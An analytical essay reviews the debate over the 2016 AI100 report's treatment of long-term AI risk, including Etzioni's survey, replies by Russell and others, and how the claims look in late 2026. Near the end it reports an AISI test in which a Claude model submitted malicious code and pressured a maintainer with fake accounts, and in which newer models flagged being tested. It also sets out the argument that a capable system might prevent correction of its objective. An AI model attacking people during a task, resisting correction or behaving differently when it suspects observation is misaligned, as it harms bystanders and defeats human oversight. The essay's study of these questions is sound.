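The last of these is also in the Strategic Plan. The NSTC addressed similar issues by quoting at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. In one of the paper's examples, designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, and the robot switches off its own vision. The NSTC also cited a paper on past AI predictions that MIRI counts as its own.

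MIRI had reason to expect worse, because other respondents had urged OSTP to ignore the subject. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on a misunderstanding of what AI is. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" had no place in serious policy discussions. AAAI, the AI researchers' association, told OSTP that most of the field was sceptical about superintelligence, but it also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The NSTC's nineteenth recommendation was that AI and safety professionals build AI safety engineering into a mature field.

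The White House's commitment to long-term research was modest, however, and neither October document set aside money for it. Obama's view was close to the NSTC's. In a *Wired* interview that MIRI quoted, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that nearer security threats mattered more, but that it was prudent to think about benchmarks that would show it coming.

### Finland

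Grosz and Stone also describe interest from a government abroad. In February 2017 Finland's prime minister invited Stone, the panel's chair, to speak at the event where he announced a new AI strategy. The invitation is weak evidence that the report influenced the strategy, because the government was already announcing it. Grosz and Stone add that governmental and scientific organisations asked them to organise workshops, without naming any.

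## The objection from people worried about long-term risk

On the day the report came out, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell objected to how the panel had treated long-term risk in Will Knight's article for MIT Technology Review. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. Russell, a scientist at Berkeley, led the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which was new that week. Knight gave each of them a short paragraph, and few other people who shared their worry seem to have answered the report directly. If the Future of Life Institute or anyone on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, published a full reply, it did not become well known.

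The previous December, Russell and Tegmark had written a rebuttal, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), to a report by Robert Atkinson, the president of the think tank ITIF, who attributed the new interest in AI safety to "Luddite-induced paranoia". The AI100 panel was much milder, and both men agreed with part of what it wrote, which may be why they wrote only short comments in response.

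### Tegmark on what is possible

Tegmark accepted the panel's conclusions about the opportunities of AI, but thought it might have dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He called the panel's claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial", and added that some AI researchers found it "too pessimistic" about what the field could build.

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, had polled AAAI fellows about superintelligence, and only a quarter of those who answered thought it would never arrive. If the panel meant the sentence to cover highly capable machines in general, and not only robots, most of the fellows who replied disagreed with it.

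The panel's confidence is also hard to reconcile with its own history of the field. In the executive summary, the panel called the rate of progress in AI "patchy and unpredictable", which is a reason to be careful about claiming that something will never be possible. Horvitz had wanted AI100 to study this unpredictability. In his founding memo, he asked what might surprise researchers "on the technical front" and how well people had predicted earlier advances in AI.

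### Russell's argument, premise by premise

Russell's comment, which he sent Knight by e-mail, is two sentences long. It contains an argument with four premises:

1. AI is not an imminent threat to humankind.
2. The panel dismissed the people who had raised long-term concerns.
3. By dismissing them, the panel implied that there is no long-term risk.
4. There is a long-term risk.

If all four claims are true, the panel left readers with a false belief about the distant future, even though it was right about the near future.

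Russell agreed with the panel about imminence and quoted its sentence on the subject with approval. His claim that the panel dismissed people is harder to support from the text. The panel named nobody who had raised long-term concerns, and directed its dismissals at the press, films and novels. By 2016, though, the press carried many warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and Knight read the report as "something of a rebuttal" to such warnings. Etzioni told Knight that "the fearmongering is not based on any data", so at least one of the report's seventeen authors had real people in mind.

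Russell was right that the report gives the impression that there is no long-term risk, but he put the conclusion more strongly than the panel had. The panel never wrote that the risk was zero, and the sentence Russell quoted doesn't imply it, since it concerns only the near term. The remark about superhuman robots supports him much better. If machines can never surpass people, then people will never lose control to machines that have surpassed them, which was the main danger Russell had in mind.

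He did not argue to Knight that the risk exists, but he and others had done so elsewhere, and their argument did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on AI risk wrote that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted work to start anyway because they thought a good outcome would take "several decades of research and coordination", much as with climate change. They also expected any catastrophe to be a side effect of what a machine was doing, not the result of a machine waking up and wanting to kill people.

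The disagreement thus depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe, and the panel offered no view on this. Waiting is reasonable for someone who thinks engineers can do it in a few years once they see what advanced AI looks like, but not for someone who thinks it takes thirty years, even if general AI is forty years away.

### The case for the panel

Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, called the report "a refreshing change" from the "so-called experts of doom". Arkin studies the implications of autonomous weapons, so he was concerned with what machines might do to people. But he was praising the report's tone, and he gave Knight no reason to think the long-term risk was small.

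Etzioni did give a reason, the lack of data, and he called the "extreme positive hype" wrong on the same grounds. Requiring data is sensible for claims about what AI can do now. It works less well for machines that do not exist, because nobody has data on how they behave, and by the same standard the panel should have left out its own remark about what is probably impossible. Etzioni expected "the extremists" to ignore the report and hoped to influence "thoughtful people". Russell and Tegmark fit neither description well, since they accepted much of the report and disputed one point each.

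Grosz and Stone described a policy of giving little weight to views the panel thought extreme. This is a normal way to keep a report readable, but the panel had to decide which views were extreme before examining them, so their absence from the report is not evidence against them. AI100's founder, Horvitz, had put loss of control on the project's list of topics. In the memo he described both a "slow, insidious" path to it and a fast one. He also connected it to ordinary engineering, writing that better methods for specifying and verifying safe behaviour would be relevant to worries about losing control.

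Ryan Calo, the legal scholar on the panel, made a more practical case a year later in "Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap" (2017). He did not think AI posed an existential threat in the foreseeable future, and argued that too much attention to one could draw policymakers and research money away from harms that AI was already causing. That argument would justify the panel's brevity even if the long-term risk were real but small. However, it applies only where long-term risk and present harms compete for the same money and attention, as they do when a legislature has time for one hearing on AI. Some donors who pay for research on superintelligence might never have paid for research on biased sentencing software, and the panel could have added a paragraph on long-term risk with almost no extra work.

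Brooks (2017), another panel member, was blunter. He wrote that there was "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and about its effect on jobs, and he praised a New York Times article in which Etzioni argued against the idea that AI is an existential threat.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni continued the dispute in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, less than three weeks after the report appeared. He argued against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, not the critics of AI100, but the exchange is relevant because one of the report's authors and one of its critics explained their reasons at greater length.

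Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions, and he presented a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) answered.

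| Answer | Share of the 80 who replied | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He combined the last two rows, which made up 92.5 percent of the answers, and concluded that few experts saw superintelligence as a threat.

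Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom did ask researchers about danger in his survey. By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of the respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

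They also denied that the two surveys conflicted. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50 percent chance of even human-level AI. Bostrom thought the survey gave too little weight to late dates, and had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

These objections refute Etzioni's conclusion. His survey is evidence about timing, and it is fairly coarse, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and one who expected it in 2500 would have chosen the same answer. It does support the panel's view that nothing drastic was imminent. All 80 fellows expected no superintelligence within ten years, and when that period ended in March 2026, no publicly known system had met Bostrom's definition.

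Dafoe and Russell also overreached in places. They suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but most of the fellows never replied, and expecting something to happen is weaker than thinking it inevitable. They also cited Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens, and AI has a history of researchers who promised too much.

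The most useful part of their reply describes the danger as "the unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying a system that pursues its objectives more intelligently than the people who specified them. The system doesn't have to be malicious. If its objective is slightly wrong, a weak system causes a nuisance that someone can correct, but a strong enough system might prevent the correction. The 2016 panel had reassured readers that there were no machines with lasting goals of their own, but that doesn't answer this argument, because here people supply the goal.

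Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed what he saw as agreement that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

### What AI100's later panels concluded

AI100's second panel, chaired by Michael Littman, annotated the 2016 report in 2021. In *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2021) observed that the first panel had often mentioned a possible harm and then balanced it with an abstract picture of a better future. They wrote that many of these harms were "no longer hypothetical". They meant mainly social and ethical harms, and their summary of the annotations does not discuss superhuman robots.

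The second panel briefly addressed loss of control. In AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), it wrote that the implications of "losing meaningful control" become more concerning as AI grows more capable and society relies on it more. It then mentioned research on making AI less dependent on "easily misspecified" objectives and, five years after Russell objected, cited a progress report from the centre he leads. The panel gave nearly all the remaining space to current dangers such as biased algorithms and disinformation, in line with Calo's priorities.

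The second panel was cautious about general AI. In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel classed all the leading applications as narrow and thought that AI might never gain common sense without a closer connection to the physical world. But it also described language models that, once trained, could do well on difficult tasks "immediately or with just a small amount of retraining". That already conflicts with the first panel's statement that each application takes years of research and has to be built individually. New evidence may not explain the whole change of view, since the panels had only one member in common, the roboticist Julie Shah.

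The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Its conclusion about science-fiction risks, as reported by Smith, nearly reverses that of the 2016 overview. A one-line summary on Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". But according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the third panel also found that scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, is hitting limits, and that AI "is not yet paying its way".

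### The disputed claims in late 2026

The claim that every application needs its own years of construction has failed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, against about one hour in March 2025. These are general-purpose models that nobody built for the test's tasks. Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that general purpose AI "remains science fiction", which has held up poorly for the same reason. Their example of a car that cannot fold laundry may hold up better, because METR tests mostly software work and not robots.

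A related forecast now looks very doubtful. In the 2016 policy chapter, reproduced in AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021), the first panel expected people to concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, both of which require complex reasoning.

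People disagree about whether progress has been gradual. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A steady doubling is gradual in that no single month stands out, and it is compatible with the panel's prediction of no sudden jumps in technique. But the panel valued gradual progress because it would give society time to adapt, and at this rate that length grows about tenfold in a year. If AI has advanced faster than governance, society has not had enough time to adapt.

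The panel also thought it unlikely that near-term systems would choose on their own to harm people. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour has improved.

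Anthropic (October 2026), in "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident", noted that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. One can also argue about whether a model "chooses" anything, or whether 2026 was still the near term for people writing in 2016, so this claim is contested too. The incident falls far short of a threat to humankind, but it is the kind of evidence Etzioni said was missing, and it supports Dafoe and Russell's view that a system can act harmfully without spontaneous malice.

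The panel also forecast that machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" were unlikely in the near future. Current models pursue a goal through work that would take a person several days, which is more persistence than most people expected in 2016. But people assign those goals, and the panel probably meant machines that keep goals of their own.

The central claim, that AI poses no threat to humankind by 2030, has held so far but can't be judged until the period ends. Even then, the absence of a catastrophe would not show that there had been no cause for concern, because a catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance of happening usually doesn't happen. The continued absence of superhuman robots can't prove the panel's remark about them either, though building one would refute it.

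Some researchers still hold a view close to the panel's. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, which is some evidence against this claim but does not show whether the gap is closing.

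They share the panel's expectation of slow adaptation, but not the parts of its view that Tegmark and Russell disputed. Their argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI being impossible, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence follows. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, whereas the 2016 panel saw few risks large enough to need such a defence.
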